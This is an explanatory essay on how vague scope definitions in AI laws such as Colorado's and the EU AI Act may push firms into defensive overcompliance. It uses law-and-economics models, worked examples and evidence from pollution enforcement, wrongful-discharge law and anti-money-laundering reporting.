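# Vague scope definitions and defensive overcompliance in AI regulation

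## What a scope definition does, and what counts as overcompliance

A scope definition is the part of a law that sets out which firms, systems and decisions it covers, and therefore who is subject to its duties, deadlines and penalties. These definitions are hard to write for AI because the same general-purpose model can rank job applicants for one customer and proofread menus for another. Critics of AI laws often complain that firms unsure where the boundary lies will apply the rules far beyond it, harming the people the laws are meant to protect. This behaviour is usually called defensive overcompliance. People have made the same complaint about American health privacy law, European privacy law and disability access law, all of which have a longer record to examine.

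Most of the AI laws in dispute are risk-based, meaning they impose duties on uses that could seriously harm people and leave most other uses alone. American states have mostly built theirs around "consequential decisions", which affect a person's access to things such as work, credit, housing, insurance, education or health care. Colorado passed the first broad law of this kind in 2024, then repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before it had taken effect. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the new start date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The new act covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences a consequential decision. ADMT is technology that processes personal data to make or help make decisions about people.

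The EU AI Act starts instead from the use a system's maker intends for it. Among the systems the act permits, those in its "high-risk" category carry the heaviest duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into that category. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under existing EU law, or its intended use can appear on a list covering eight areas, including employment. Duties for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

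### An employer with three tools

Suppose a retailer with shops in Denver and Dublin buys three tools. One ranks job applicants by their résumés, one listens to interviews and writes a summary for the hiring manager, and one draws up the weekly shift rota. The retailer's lawyer has to decide which tools the AI laws cover.

The ranker is easy to classify, at least in those two cities. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists ranking among the ways a tool's output can affect a decision. The European draft treats ranking tools as high-risk even where recruiters can override them. But California's privacy rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. The same ranker may fall outside those rules if a recruiter really makes the choice.

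An interview summariser is harder to classify. Colorado's act excludes tools used solely to summarise information for human review. But if the summary includes a remark that the candidate seemed unsure about teamwork, that looks like an inference about a person, and a related provision denies the exclusion to systems whose inferences materially influence the outcome. The European Commission would probably exclude a tool that only presents facts, such as an unaltered employment history, and include one that assesses suitability. A summary falls between the two, since choosing what to leave out of a forty-minute interview already involves some judgement.

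Whether the rota software is covered depends on details that the lawyer may not know. Colorado lists "routine scheduling" as a low-stakes process only if it does not materially influence things such as pay, and an hourly worker's pay depends on the shifts she is given. In Dublin, the answer depends on the software's inputs. The Commission's draft treats a scheduler as high-risk if it assigns shifts based on punctuality or customer ratings, but not if it assigns them based on the availability that workers have entered themselves.

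For each tool, the lawyer must settle whether the law applies and what it then requires. The more it requires, the more a mistake about coverage matters. Under Colorado's act, the retailer must tell applicants that it uses the technology, explain the technology's role within thirty days of an adverse outcome, give applicants a way to correct wrong data and request human review, and keep records for three years. A prominent public notice near the point of contact satisfies the duty to tell people beforehand. Posting one may well cost less than an hour of the lawyer's time, so a retailer unsure whether the act covers its rota tool might list all three tools on the notice. The European duties are too heavy to accept so readily. They include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight, according to *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law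 firm McCann FitzGerald.

A law's duties can also be unclear even when its scope is clear. Colorado's act requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a firm can know that the act covers its ranker but not how many reviewers to hire.

### Vague and broad definitions

Complaints about AI laws often confuse vagueness with breadth. A definition is vague when its boundary is uncertain, so that informed readers disagree about whether it covers a case. It is broad when it covers many cases, whether or not anyone doubts that it covers them. The influence test, the part of a definition that sets how much a system must contribute to a decision before the law applies, can be vague, broad, both, or neither.

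| | Clear boundary | Vague boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Privacy laws in most states that have them: profiling is any form of automated processing | Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed: AI output that assists a decision and is "capable of altering the outcome" |
| Narrow | Privacy laws in Connecticut, Texas and some other states: profiling is solely automated processing | Virginia's House Bill 747, a 2024 proposal: AI that is a "controlling factor", with no definition of the phrase |

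The privacy-law examples come from White & Case's *Automated decision making emerges as an early target of state AI regulation* (2025), and the others from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024), which sets the wording of rival bills side by side. The sorting is a matter of degree. Even "solely automated" is open to dispute when a firm has an employee routinely click "approve" on hundreds of decisions a day. Still, the difference between the columns is real. A reader of the Virginia bill would know that it covered few systems but have little idea which ones.

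Broad definitions and vague ones need different remedies. Suppose a state's employers run 1,000 tools. If a definition plainly covers 900 of them, the owners may spend a great deal of money, but they are spending it on what the legislature ordered. Clarifying that definition would save them nothing. If the state wants to reduce the spending, it can cover fewer tools or require less of their owners. If another definition covers 50 tools and leaves the owners of 300 more guessing whether they are covered, narrowing it further may not help those owners. They need examples, thresholds or a ruling.

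Colorado's 2026 act both tightens the influence test and lists technologies that fall outside its scope, among them calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls. *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), a post on Data Privacy and Security Insider, a blog for privacy lawyers, welcomed the change by contrasting it with "treating every AI-adjacent business tool as a high-risk system". The 2024 act did not go that far, since it covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, and it exempted narrow procedural tasks. The phrase is a loose aside, but a firm that took it literally would have applied the old law to all its software.

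### Three forms of overcompliance

A company can overcomply by applying a law's requirements to a system the law does not cover. On the Commission's draft reading, the Dublin retailer would be doing this if its rota used only workers' stated availability and it still put the rota through the full high-risk procedure. Advice can encourage this. Faegre Drinker (2026) lists "shift-scheduling algorithms" among the tools that the Commission treats as presumptively high-risk, while McCann FitzGerald, summarising the same draft, includes only schedulers that rely on behavioural signals.

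A firm can also do more than the law requires for a system the law covers. Colorado's act requires a notice before the ranker runs. If a retailer makes every applicant sign a consent form, it adds a step the act does not require, and some applicants will give up at that step.

A firm can also abandon a lawful activity altogether, by dropping the summariser or no longer taking applications from Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, another law firm's commentary, reports that many in the technology industry expected the 2024 act to make companies avoid doing business in the state. This is a forecast by people with a stake in the outcome, about a law that never took effect, and should be weighed as a forecast. Abandoning an activity counts as defensive only if the firm does it to avoid legal risk, so a retailer that drops its ranker because the paperwork costs more than the ranker saves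 does not qualify.

Undercompliance, the opposite failure, is not doing what a rule requires in a case it covers. The retailer might decide that the ranker only advises, because a person signs off every hire, and so file nothing in Dublin. Under the Commission's draft, however, human involvement does not change a system's class, though it can help to show that the task is merely procedural or preparatory. The same firm can make both mistakes at once, for example by documenting the rota at length while failing to document the ranker.

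All of these labels assume that somebody knows where the boundary is, but when a definition is vague, informed people disagree about where it is. If half the competent lawyers in Denver think the act covers the summariser, a firm that treats it as covered is being careful, and no one can yet call that excessive. Overcompliance is easiest to establish where no informed reader would think the definition covers the case, or where a court or regulator has since settled the question.

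### Good practice beyond the law

Many firms do more than the law requires for reasons other than fear of legal risk. A retailer may test its rota for bias because staff keep quitting or because its managers think it right. Such testing is voluntary good practice if the firm would continue it without the legal risk, and defensive overcompliance if it would stop. Outsiders can rarely observe which is the case, because an audit looks much the same whether the firm does it by conviction or on legal advice.

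What looks like overcompliance with the AI Act may be ordinary compliance with another law, which can mislead anyone counting cases. In its draft, the Commission reminds firms that a system exempt from the high-risk duties may still fall under the EU's data protection law or its directive on platform work. Faegre Drinker advises employers to look at systems outside the high-risk category too, in case they affect workplace fairness, employee relations or discrimination risk. A decent employer might care about the first two anyway, and the third is a legal exposure under a different statute.

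The best available clue to why a firm runs these audits is whether they continue once the law becomes clearer. If a regulator announces that availability-only rotas are outside the law's scope and the audits stop the next quarter, the firm was probably running them out of fear. If the audits continue, the firm may value them, but it may equally be keeping them out of habit.

### Rules and standards

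The usual economic explanation for why legislators write vague definitions comes from Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Legislators decide the content of a rule in advance, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a court decides the content of a standard afterwards, as when it judges whether somebody's speed was excessive. Rules usually take more work to write, because the legislature has to settle the right answer for cases that have not happened yet. Standards take more work to use, because each person must predict what a court would decide, and then the court must decide it.

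Leaving out the court's costs, a rule is cheaper than a standard when *N*(*s* − *r*) > *F*, where *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule, *N* is the number of firms that need to know how the law applies to them, *s* is what each spends on interpreting a standard, and *r* is what each spends on looking up a rule. With invented figures, if 10,000 employers would each pay $2,000 for an opinion on the phrase "non-de minimis factor", which Colorado's act uses, and $200 to check a list, then it is worth spending up to $18 million extra to draft the list. Rules compare less well when the technology changes every few months and the legislature must pay *F* repeatedly.

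Kaplow's other argument, which bears more directly on overcompliance, is that when people can find out cheaply what a law requires, their conduct is more likely to match it. When finding out is expensive, a firm may guess instead, and the cost of advice alone does not determine whether it overestimates or underestimates the requirements.

Kaplow also distinguished when a law is given its content from how detailed that content is, and he restated the distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A crude rule, such as one covering "any tool that ranks applicants", will catch some harmless tools and miss some harmful ones, so a legislature can fix vagueness and create bad coverage at the same time. Real statutes mix rules and standards. Colorado's list of excluded technologies works as a rule, since nobody needs a legal opinion to know that a spell-checker is excluded, while its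 influence test is a standard. The European draft guidelines are an attempt to supply content after enactment and before the first lawsuit, although McCann FitzGerald notes that they will not be legally binding.

### The claim and what would test it

The claim is that a vague scope definition causes firms to apply a law well outside its boundary, and that much of the resulting harm falls on the people the law exists to protect. Good evidence would show firms treating plainly uncovered cases as covered, and doing so less once someone clarifies the boundary without moving it. It would also show harm to people in the protected group, such as a patient whose relatives cannot get information or a job applicant rejected because of her address.

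Several findings would count against the claim that vague scope definitions cause defensive overcompliance. Firms might use an unclear boundary as an excuse to do nothing. They might overcomply just as much under definitions that are broad and clear, in which case the cause is more likely to be penalties, lawsuits or cautious suppliers. Or the extra steps might turn out to help people. Industry predictions and law firm notes are weaker evidence in either direction, because they record what someone expects or advises, and firms do not always follow legal advice.

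Total compliance spending is also a poor guide. If half the employers in a state audit their rotas needlessly and the other half ignore their ranking systems, average spending may look reasonable. Distinguishing that state from one where the law is working requires evidence about which systems received attention.

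## How an uncertain rule changes what a firm does

The standard economic model of how people respond to uncertain law predicts that they may overcomply or undercomply, and it gives conditions for each. Richard Craswell and John Calfee set it out in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and returned to it in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They considered standards such as "reasonable" care, where a firm knows that the law applies to it but must guess how much a court will demand. With a vague scope definition, the firm must guess whether the law applies at all. Similar reasoning works for both problems, although the second needs a different calculation.

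### Choosing how much care to take

Suppose a firm must choose a level of care, *x*, such as the amount of bias testing it runs on a hiring tool. Care costs *c*(*x*). Later a court decides how much care the law required, and the firm pays a penalty *D* if it took less than that. The firm does not know how much the court will require, but it can estimate *G*(*x*), the chance that the court will find *x* too low. If the firm cares only about its average costs, it chooses the *x* that minimises *c*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*D*.

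When everyone knows how much care the law requires, a firm's chance of being held liable, *G*, is 1 below that level and 0 at or above it, so the firm takes exactly that much care, provided that this costs less than the penalty. Uncertainty makes *G* fall gradually instead, which has two opposing effects. A firm that takes the care most lawyers would recommend may still have an even chance of being held liable, and since a little more care lowers that chance, it has a reason to go further. But a firm that takes far too little care now has some chance of escaping liability, which weakens its reason to take care.

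Some invented figures show how the two effects compare. Let each unit of care cost 1, let the penalty be 100, and let the firm's beliefs about the required level follow a bell curve centred on 50. The standard deviation measures how vague the law is. The firm thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the required level lies within one standard deviation of 50.

| Standard deviation | Best level of care above zero | Chance of liability at that level | Expected cost at that level | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the firm chooses |
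|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear law) | 50 | 0% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 60.2 | 2% | 62.3 | 100 | 60.2 |
| 20 | 73.5 | 12% | 85.5 | 99.4 | 73.5 |
| 35 | 67.9 | 30% | 98.4 | 92.3 | 0 |

The firm keeps adding care until one more unit, which costs 1, would cut its chance of liability by only one percentage point. When the standard deviation is 5, the chance falls steeply around 50 and is already small by 60, so the firm stops there. When it is 20, each unit near 50 lowers the chance by less, but the firm keeps adding care past 60 because the extra units are still worth their cost. When it is 35, even the best positive level of care leaves the firm with a 30% chance of paying the penalty. There is also nearly an 8% chance that the court would have required no care, so the firm does better to spend nothing and risk the penalty.

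In this example, care rises to a peak of about 74 as the law becomes vaguer, then drops to zero when the standard deviation passes 30. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), a survey of this literature, similarly concludes that vagueness usually leads to too much care unless the people deciding cases hold very different views.

Firms would give up at different points, because care costs some of them more than others. With a standard deviation of 20, a firm that pays 0.5 for each unit of care would choose about 83, while one that pays 1.25 would do nothing. Both would choose 50 if the law were clear. So a vague law can lead one firm to overcomply and its competitor to undercomply.

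Some of this spread may be useful. In *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) argue that a single clear standard leads firms with very different costs of care to take the same amount of it, when it would be better for those with lower costs to take more. Uncertainty leads firms to choose different levels of care without the legislature writing a separate rule for each. They also suggest that firms guess what the law requires partly from their own circumstances, so a firm with low costs of care will tend to believe that the law demands more of it.

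### Flat and graduated penalties

The example used a flat penalty, but in Craswell and Calfee's main case a liable firm pays for the harm it causes, which falls as it takes more care. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics, derive the condition for overcompliance in this case. They compare the firm's choice with the level of care that is best for society as a whole. Starting from that level, the firm will take still more care if

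When a rule is uncertain, one more unit of care lowers a firm's chance of being held liable and also prevents some harm. The firm has an incentive to take more than the socially optimal level of care if, at that level, the fall in its chance of liability multiplied by the total harm it would pay for is greater than its chance of escaping liability multiplied by the harm that the extra unit of care prevents.

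Taking more care makes a firm less likely to have to pay, which is a private gain. It also reduces harm to other people, but the firm ignores part of that benefit because it may never have to pay for the harm. The firm overcomplies when, at the best level of care, its private gain is larger than the benefit it ignores. The two need not be equal, even when courts are as likely to require too much care as too little. Calfee and Craswell work through a case in which the firm's beliefs are symmetric around the best level of care and find that it will usually overcomply. The exception is when the best level of care would remove almost all the risk, because the firm then has little harm left to pay for and so little reason to take extra care.

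The firm's reason to overcomply depends on its paying full damages even if it falls only slightly short of the standard. Under what Calfee and Craswell call an incremental damage rule, it pays only for the harm that the missing care would have prevented, and they find that uncertainty can then lead only to undercompliance. Schwartz illustrates the rule with legal scholar Marcel Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose the best height for the fence is ten feet, but courts wrongly demand eleven. An owner who builds a ten-foot fence is liable only for balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, since higher balls would have cleared the taller fence too. The extra foot would cost more than the harm from those balls, since otherwise ten feet would not be the best height, so the owner leaves the fence as it is.

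Courts often cannot separate the harm a violation caused from the harm that would have happened anyway. It is hard to know, for example, whether a speeding driver would have hit somebody at a lawful speed. Schwartz thinks courts frequently ignore the question and make the driver pay for all the harm. A statute that fines firms a fixed sum per violation also works more like the flat penalty.

Suppose that the firm in the worked example pays 2 for each unit by which it falls short, instead of 100 for any shortfall. Another unit of care costs 1 and saves 2 if the court's line turns out to be higher, so the firm stops at 50, where the odds of that are even. It chooses 50 whether the standard deviation is 5 or 35. Raising the flat penalty has a much cruder effect. With a standard deviation of 35, a penalty of 100 leads the firm to do nothing, while a penalty of 200 leads it to choose about 95,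 nearly twice the middle estimate of what the law requires. This is one reason Calfee and Craswell reject the usual advice to raise penalties whenever violators have a good chance of escaping. They find that reducing the penalty may be the right correction where firms are already inclined to overcomply.

### Deciding whether the law applies

With a vague scope definition, a firm's decision is closer to a yes-or-no choice between treating a tool as covered and complying, or leaving it alone. Let *C* be the cost of complying for one tool, *p* the chance that the law covers it, *q* the chance that a regulator or claimant catches a firm that should have complied but didn't, and *L* the penalty. If complying removes all the risk, a firm that minimises its expected costs will comply when *pqL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*qL*).

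Suppose that complying costs $40,000, the penalty is $2 million, and violators have a 20% chance of being caught. The firm will comply if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the law covers a tool, so it will comply even if its lawyer puts that chance at one in seven. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the threshold rises to 40%. If the chance of being caught is 1%, the expected penalty is $20,000 even for a tool that the law certainly covers. That is less than the cost of complying, so the firm will not comply for any of its tools, and clarifying the definition would make no difference.

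These thresholds determine what kind of mistake the firm makes. If a firm has forty tools in the doubtful zone, each with a 25% chance of being covered, a court would eventually find that the law covers ten of them. When the chance of being caught is 20%, the firm complies for all forty and spends $1.2 million on the thirty tools that the law does not cover. With the same definition but a 5% chance of being caught, it complies for none, not even the ten that the legislature meant to reach.

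If the law's duties are vague too, the firm may comply and still be penalized. Suppose there is an even chance that a regulator will find its efforts inadequate, perhaps because the statute asks only for what is "reasonable". Complying then removes only half the risk, so the thresholds double, from 10% to 20% and from 40% to 80%. Schwartz describes a separate group of models in which people either obey the law or break it. Mistakes by courts always reduce compliance in these models, because some people who obey are punished and some who disobey are not. People in these models cannot overcomply because they can do no more than obey, whereas a firm that is unsure about scope can overcomply by following a law that does not apply to it.

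Regulators also tend to pursue the clearest violations first, which lowers the risk of not complying for tools that the rule may not cover. Suppose a firm's lawyer thinks the rule almost certainly covers its résumé ranker but has only a 15% chance of covering its rota tool. If the regulator caught 20% of violations involving either kind of tool, not complying for the rota tool would cost the firm $60,000 on average, so it would pay the $40,000 to comply. But if the regulator concentrates on hiring tools and catches only 5% of violations involving rotas, the expected cost falls to $15,000 and the firm does not pay to comply for the rota tool.

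### The cost of finding out

A firm that is unsure whether a tool is covered can pay for a legal opinion. Suppose the opinion settles the question and costs *A*, complying costs *C*, and the probability that the tool is covered is *p*. A firm that complies without an opinion pays *C*. A firm that buys one pays *A* + *pC* on average, because it complies only if the tool turns out to be covered. The opinion therefore saves (1 − *p*)*C* in compliance costs on average, and buying it is cheaper only when *A* is less than that. An opinion that costs more than complying is never worth buying.

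Firms are likely to apply cheap duties to everything. Suppose posting a notice costs $300, a legal opinion on whether a tool is covered costs $2,000, and a firm faces a $2 million penalty with a 20% chance of being caught. The firm will post the notice for any tool with more than about a one in 1,300 chance of being covered, and it has no reason to find out which tools are covered, because the opinion costs more than the notice. The firm loses very little by this, but the people who read the notices may lose something, because an applicant can't tell from a notice listing every tool the firm owns which one ranked her.

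A firm has more reason to get a legal opinion when compliance is expensive. For a tool with a 25% chance of being covered, a $10,000 opinion reduces the expected cost to $20,000, compared with $40,000 for complying without asking. But sometimes the lawyer needs an engineer's help, for example when the answer depends on which data a vendor's software uses. If finding out costs $35,000, the expected total rises to $45,000, and a firm facing a 20% chance of being caught will comply for every doubtful tool. A firm facing a 5% chance will comply for none of them, since the expected penalty on each is only $25,000. High sorting costs therefore discourage firms from complying only where the law applies, and the level of enforcement determines whether they comply for every doubtful tool or for none.

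A lawyer's opinion may not settle much either. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* presents a model in which judges and advisers both make random errors about what the law requires, so different lawyers will often give very different odds for the same case. The paper's experiment, with 215 law students and four cases, largely confirmed the model's predictions, one of which was that a lawyer's estimate of what a court will do closely follows her own opinion of the case. A firm that hears "15%" from one lawyer might have heard "50%" from another, and with the 40% threshold in the first example above, those answers would lead to opposite decisions.

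### Evidence from paper mills and students

Studies of water pollution provide some good field evidence that firms leave themselves a margin of safety. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, studied 251 large American pulp and paper mills in 28 states, using monthly records for fourteen years between 1990 and 2004. Each mill's permit set numerical limits on two pollutants, suspended solids and organic waste that uses up oxygen in the water. On average, the mills discharged about 30% of the solids and less than 40% of the organic waste they were allowed, and in a typical month about 1% of them exceeded a limit.

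Shimshack and Ward studied whether enforcement affected mills that were already well within the law. Regulators fined mills only 39 times in the whole period, for an average of about $32,700. In the year after a fine, other mills in the same state cut their discharges by about 6% for organic waste and 8% for solids. Mills near their limits made larger cuts, but other mills cut too. A simple comparison of discharges in the year before and the year after a fine gave similar results.

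Shimshack and Ward tested the explanation that a mill cannot fully control what it discharges. Treatment relies on micro-organisms that respond to temperature and acidity, and equipment fails. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills whose median discharge was less than half the limit, so even mills that were usually well within the limit risked a violation. For organic waste, they found that the mills most exposed to accidental violations responded most strongly to fines. They found no such pattern for solids, and they think the reduction in solids was partly a side effect of efforts to control organic waste, since the same treatment removes both.

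The mill study supports the part of the model in which firms buy extra safety, but the mills were uncertain about their own discharges and how strict the regulator would be, while the limits were perfectly clear. The comparison is still fair, because Calfee and Craswell note that random errors in measuring a firm's conduct affect its incentives in the same way as uncertainty about the standard. But it does not carry over easily to scope, because every mill knew that it needed a permit. The study also did not try to explain why the mills were already so far below their limits. The extra caution had an obvious benefit, since it made the rivers cleaner.

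Enforcement also seems to work mainly through fines. In earlier work on the same industry, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine raised compliance much more than an additional inspection did, and that nonmonetary sanctions had no detectable effect. If that holds elsewhere, warning letters under a new AI law would do little to raise or lower firms' compliance.

In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004) tested the effect of uncertainty by giving 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 27 choices, two of them with real money at stake. In each round, a student could keep 40 shekels, or take 30 more and risk being caught and fined. On average, gambling always earned more than keeping the 40 shekels. When the students knew both the size of the fine and the odds of being caught, they gambled 75 times out of a possible 132. When they knew only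 that the fine was one of two amounts and the odds one of two percentages, but not which was more likely, they gambled 31 times. Uncertainty made them much more cautious, although the expected fine was the same.

Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, found evidence against overcompliance with vague laws. They gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States different versions of one hypothetical scenario, all with the same expected sanction. The students were less likely to comply when the uncertainty came from the law's imprecise content than when the law was clear but its enforcement was patchy.

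The yes-or-no model cannot account for that result because it multiplies the probabilities together. If a tool has a 40% chance of being covered and a violation has a 20% chance of being caught, the overall chance of a penalty is 8%. A tool that is certainly covered, in a state where regulators catch 8% of violations, carries the same risk, so a firm that follows the model will treat the two alike. Feldman and Teichman's students did not treat such cases alike, possibly because an unclear law makes it easier for people to tell themselves that they are doing nothing wrong.

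The two experiments are compatible, since Baker and colleagues varied the fine and the odds of being caught, while Feldman and Teichman varied the source of the uncertainty. The second is closer to the question of scope, and it fits less well with the view that vague definitions cause overcompliance. But its subjects were students answering a survey, with no company to protect and no lawyer to consult. Attitudes to uncertainty also vary. *Ambiguity and enforcement* (Calford and DeAngelo, 2022) concludes from a theoretical model that police should conceal how they allocate their resources if criminals dislike uncertainty, and reveal it if criminals are drawn to it.

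### Risk aversion and other complications

These calculations assume a risk-neutral firm, which treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million as equal to losing $20,000. Many firms would not, because a large enough loss could ruin them. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to overcomply when a liable firm pays for all the harm it causes. In the yes-or-no calculation, if managers fear a $2 million penalty as much as a risk-neutral firm would fear a $4 million one, the threshold falls from 10% to 5% when the chance of being caught is 20%, and from 40% to 20% when that chance is 5%. If they fear the penalty as much as a risk-neutral firm would fear a $10 million one, even the firm with a 1% chance of being caught will comply for tools that are more than 40% likely to be covered.

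A very small firm may behave in the opposite way. If it has only $300,000 to lose, bankruptcy limits its loss from a $2 million penalty to that amount, and with a 20% chance of being caught its threshold is 67%. A start-up might therefore reasonably ignore a doubtful law that a bank would follow strictly. Which effect is stronger in a particular firm depends partly on who makes the decision, since a manager who would lose her job over a fine may be more cautious than the firm's owners would like.

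People also obey laws for reasons other than fear of penalties. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, describes an experiment in which people did less of a risky activity simply because a public announcement told them how much was socially desirable, with no penalty attached. The reviewer finds this puzzling for negligence law, where nobody tells people precisely what reasonable care is. A vague scope definition may have the same weakness, because a firm willing to follow a rule may not realise that the rule applies to it.

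The model also treats the firm's beliefs about the law as fixed, though they may depend on what other firms have done. If courts decide what is reasonable by looking at common practice, extra care this year can become the expected level next year. In the example with a standard deviation of 5, firms respond to an expected standard of 50 by choosing 60. If courts then treat 60 as normal, firms will choose 70. Under a very vague law, the standard could instead fall over time, as widespread neglect lowers what courts think they can reasonably ask.

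Firms may strongly dislike uncertainty even when it barely changes what they do. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, a 2017 article by Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov, distinguishes the effect of uncertainty on a firm's profits from its effect on the firm's conduct. Greater uncertainty about the law makes firms worse off if larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement or if they carry larger penalties. It makes firms better off if they act only after getting advance approval from a cautious regulator. Yet the added uncertainty may only slightly raise or lower a firm's compliance effort. Baker and Raskolnikov are therefore unsurprised that large corporations lobby for clarity and sometimes accept a less favourable rule to get it. A company's complaint that a definition is vague is good evidence that the vagueness is costing it money, but weak evidence that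 it is overcomplying.

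## How lawyers, vendors and contracts widen a rule

The calculations so far have treated a firm as one decision-maker weighing its own costs. In most firms a lawyer or compliance officer interprets the law for everyone else, and she faces different consequences. If a regulator fines the retailer over its rota software, somebody will ask who approved it. If she blocks a lawful project, the store managers may complain, but nobody can show that the project would have been safe, and the money it would have made never appears in the accounts.

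In the earlier example with a 20% chance of being caught, the firm should comply if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the law covers the tool. Suppose the compliance officer bears only $500 of the $40,000 cost of complying, in extra work, but would lose $100,000 in pay and prospects if the regulator fined the firm. She will want to comply whenever the chance that the law covers the tool is above 2.5%.

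The research firm Gartner surveyed in-house lawyers to estimate what this caution costs. According to FutureCIO's *Overcautious counsel costs enterprises US$17M annually* (2026), Gartner estimates that advice that doesn't match an organisation's appetite for risk costs a median legal department's organisation $672,000 per lawyer in missed or reduced opportunities. Gartner sells advice to legal departments and relied on lawyers' own accounts, so the survey is better evidence that lawyers recognise the problem than of its size.

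Outside advisers have a commercial reason to read a law broadly. A lawyer who concludes that the law applies can go on to draft policies and train staff, work the client usually wouldn't need otherwise. Vendors of bias audits, website consent banners and accessibility software have little to sell to a firm that the law does not reach.

Lawyers can also overestimate a rule's importance in good faith, because they learn it from lawsuits. LSU Law Center's *The Litigation Bias* gives the example of informed consent. Most court opinions on a doctor's duty to obtain it come from cases in which the patient also proved malpractice, but the judges do not discuss the malpractice because it raises no new legal issue. A lawyer reading the opinions may therefore think the consent form matters more than it does. The law professors Langevoort and Rasmussen, in *Skewing the Results*, consider the caricature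 of business lawyers as worriers misleading but take the intuition behind it seriously.

### The threat of wrongful-discharge suits

American employers could traditionally fire people for almost any reason, but in the late twentieth century most state courts made exceptions. Under the implied-contract exception, an employer's oral assurances or staff handbook can create a binding promise of continued employment (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2001). The boundary is vague because a manager cannot easily tell which friendly sentence in a handbook a court will treat as a promise.

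Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, compared the risk this doctrine posed to employers, judged from published cases in six states, with the risk described in personnel and law journals. They found a "striking disparity", with the journals presenting a much greater threat than the cases supported.

An article for managers called *New Developments in Wrongful Discharge* lists eight kinds of claim, including breach of contract, and warns that they all carry "unlimited compensatory and punitive damages". American courts do not ordinarily award punitive damages for breach of contract, including breach of an implied contract.

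Accurate figures could alarm employers too. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, cites a 1980s study in which employees won 70% of cases and received $486,812 on average. The median award was $124,150, so a few very large verdicts pulled up the average. Jury figures also leave out claims that judges dismissed before trial.

Edelman and colleagues suggest only that such accounts may affect how employers respond. The best evidence of what employers did comes from Autor, Donohue and Schwab's *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, which uses differences in when state courts adopted the exceptions. The implied-contract exception reduced the share of a state's population that was employed by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. The decline was at first largest among women and younger and less-skilled workers, but later seems to have shifted to older and more-educated workers, who were the most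 likely to sue under the doctrine.

This fits the claim that fear of a vague rule can hurt the people it protects, but it cannot show how much of the fear came from advisers, because even an employer who judged the risk accurately might have hired fewer people. Autor and colleagues found no robust effect from the other two main exceptions, so employers did not react the same way to every new legal threat.

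People can also overestimate a law without an adviser. Newswise's *Employees don't understand legal rights in firings* describes a Missouri survey of workers who knew that an employer could lawfully fire someone just to save on wages. Between 45% and 58% of them still wrongly believed that certain informal statements in an offer letter or personnel manual protected employees.

### Suspicious activity reports

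American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction involves certain kinds of wrongdoing. They must also report any cash transaction above $10,000, a clear rule that launderers can evade by making smaller deposits. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains that the government left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers could not plan around it and banks would keep learning how laundering works.

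Takáts points out that the government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. In his model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is laundering. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government learns only whether the bank filed, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate.

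This example uses invented figures. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. Monitoring costs $50 per transfer, and filing a report costs $100. If the bank reports only the transfers that look suspicious, it files 260 reports, 80 of them on real laundering. Suppose the government then finds it worthwhile to investigate enough to uncover 57% of the laundering among reported transfers and 5% among the rest. The model then gives the following results.

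| Fine for each missed report | What the bank does | Share of reports that concern laundering | Laundering transfers prosecuted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Does not monitor and files nothing | No reports | 18.5 |
| $40,000 | Reports the 260 that look suspicious | 31% | 46.5 |
| $100,000 | Reports all 1,000 | 10% | 18.5 |

At the highest fine, the bank reports even transfers that look innocent. Such a transfer has a 2.7% chance of being laundering, and the government has a 5% chance of discovering it, so once the fine passes $74,000, filing a $100 report is cheaper than risking the fine. Reporting every transfer doesn't help investigators tell which ones are suspicious. Prosecutions fall back to their level under almost no fine, and the bank also pays for monitoring and filing.

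Cheap filing makes the problem worse. If a report costs $10 instead of $100, the fine must exceed about $13,000 to make the bank monitor, but any fine above $7,400 makes it report everything, so no fine can make it monitor without also reporting everything. Takáts therefore proposes charging banks a fee for each report, lowering fines, and giving banks that report well a period without fines. He also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more on its own, which is enough to make banks more anxious to file.

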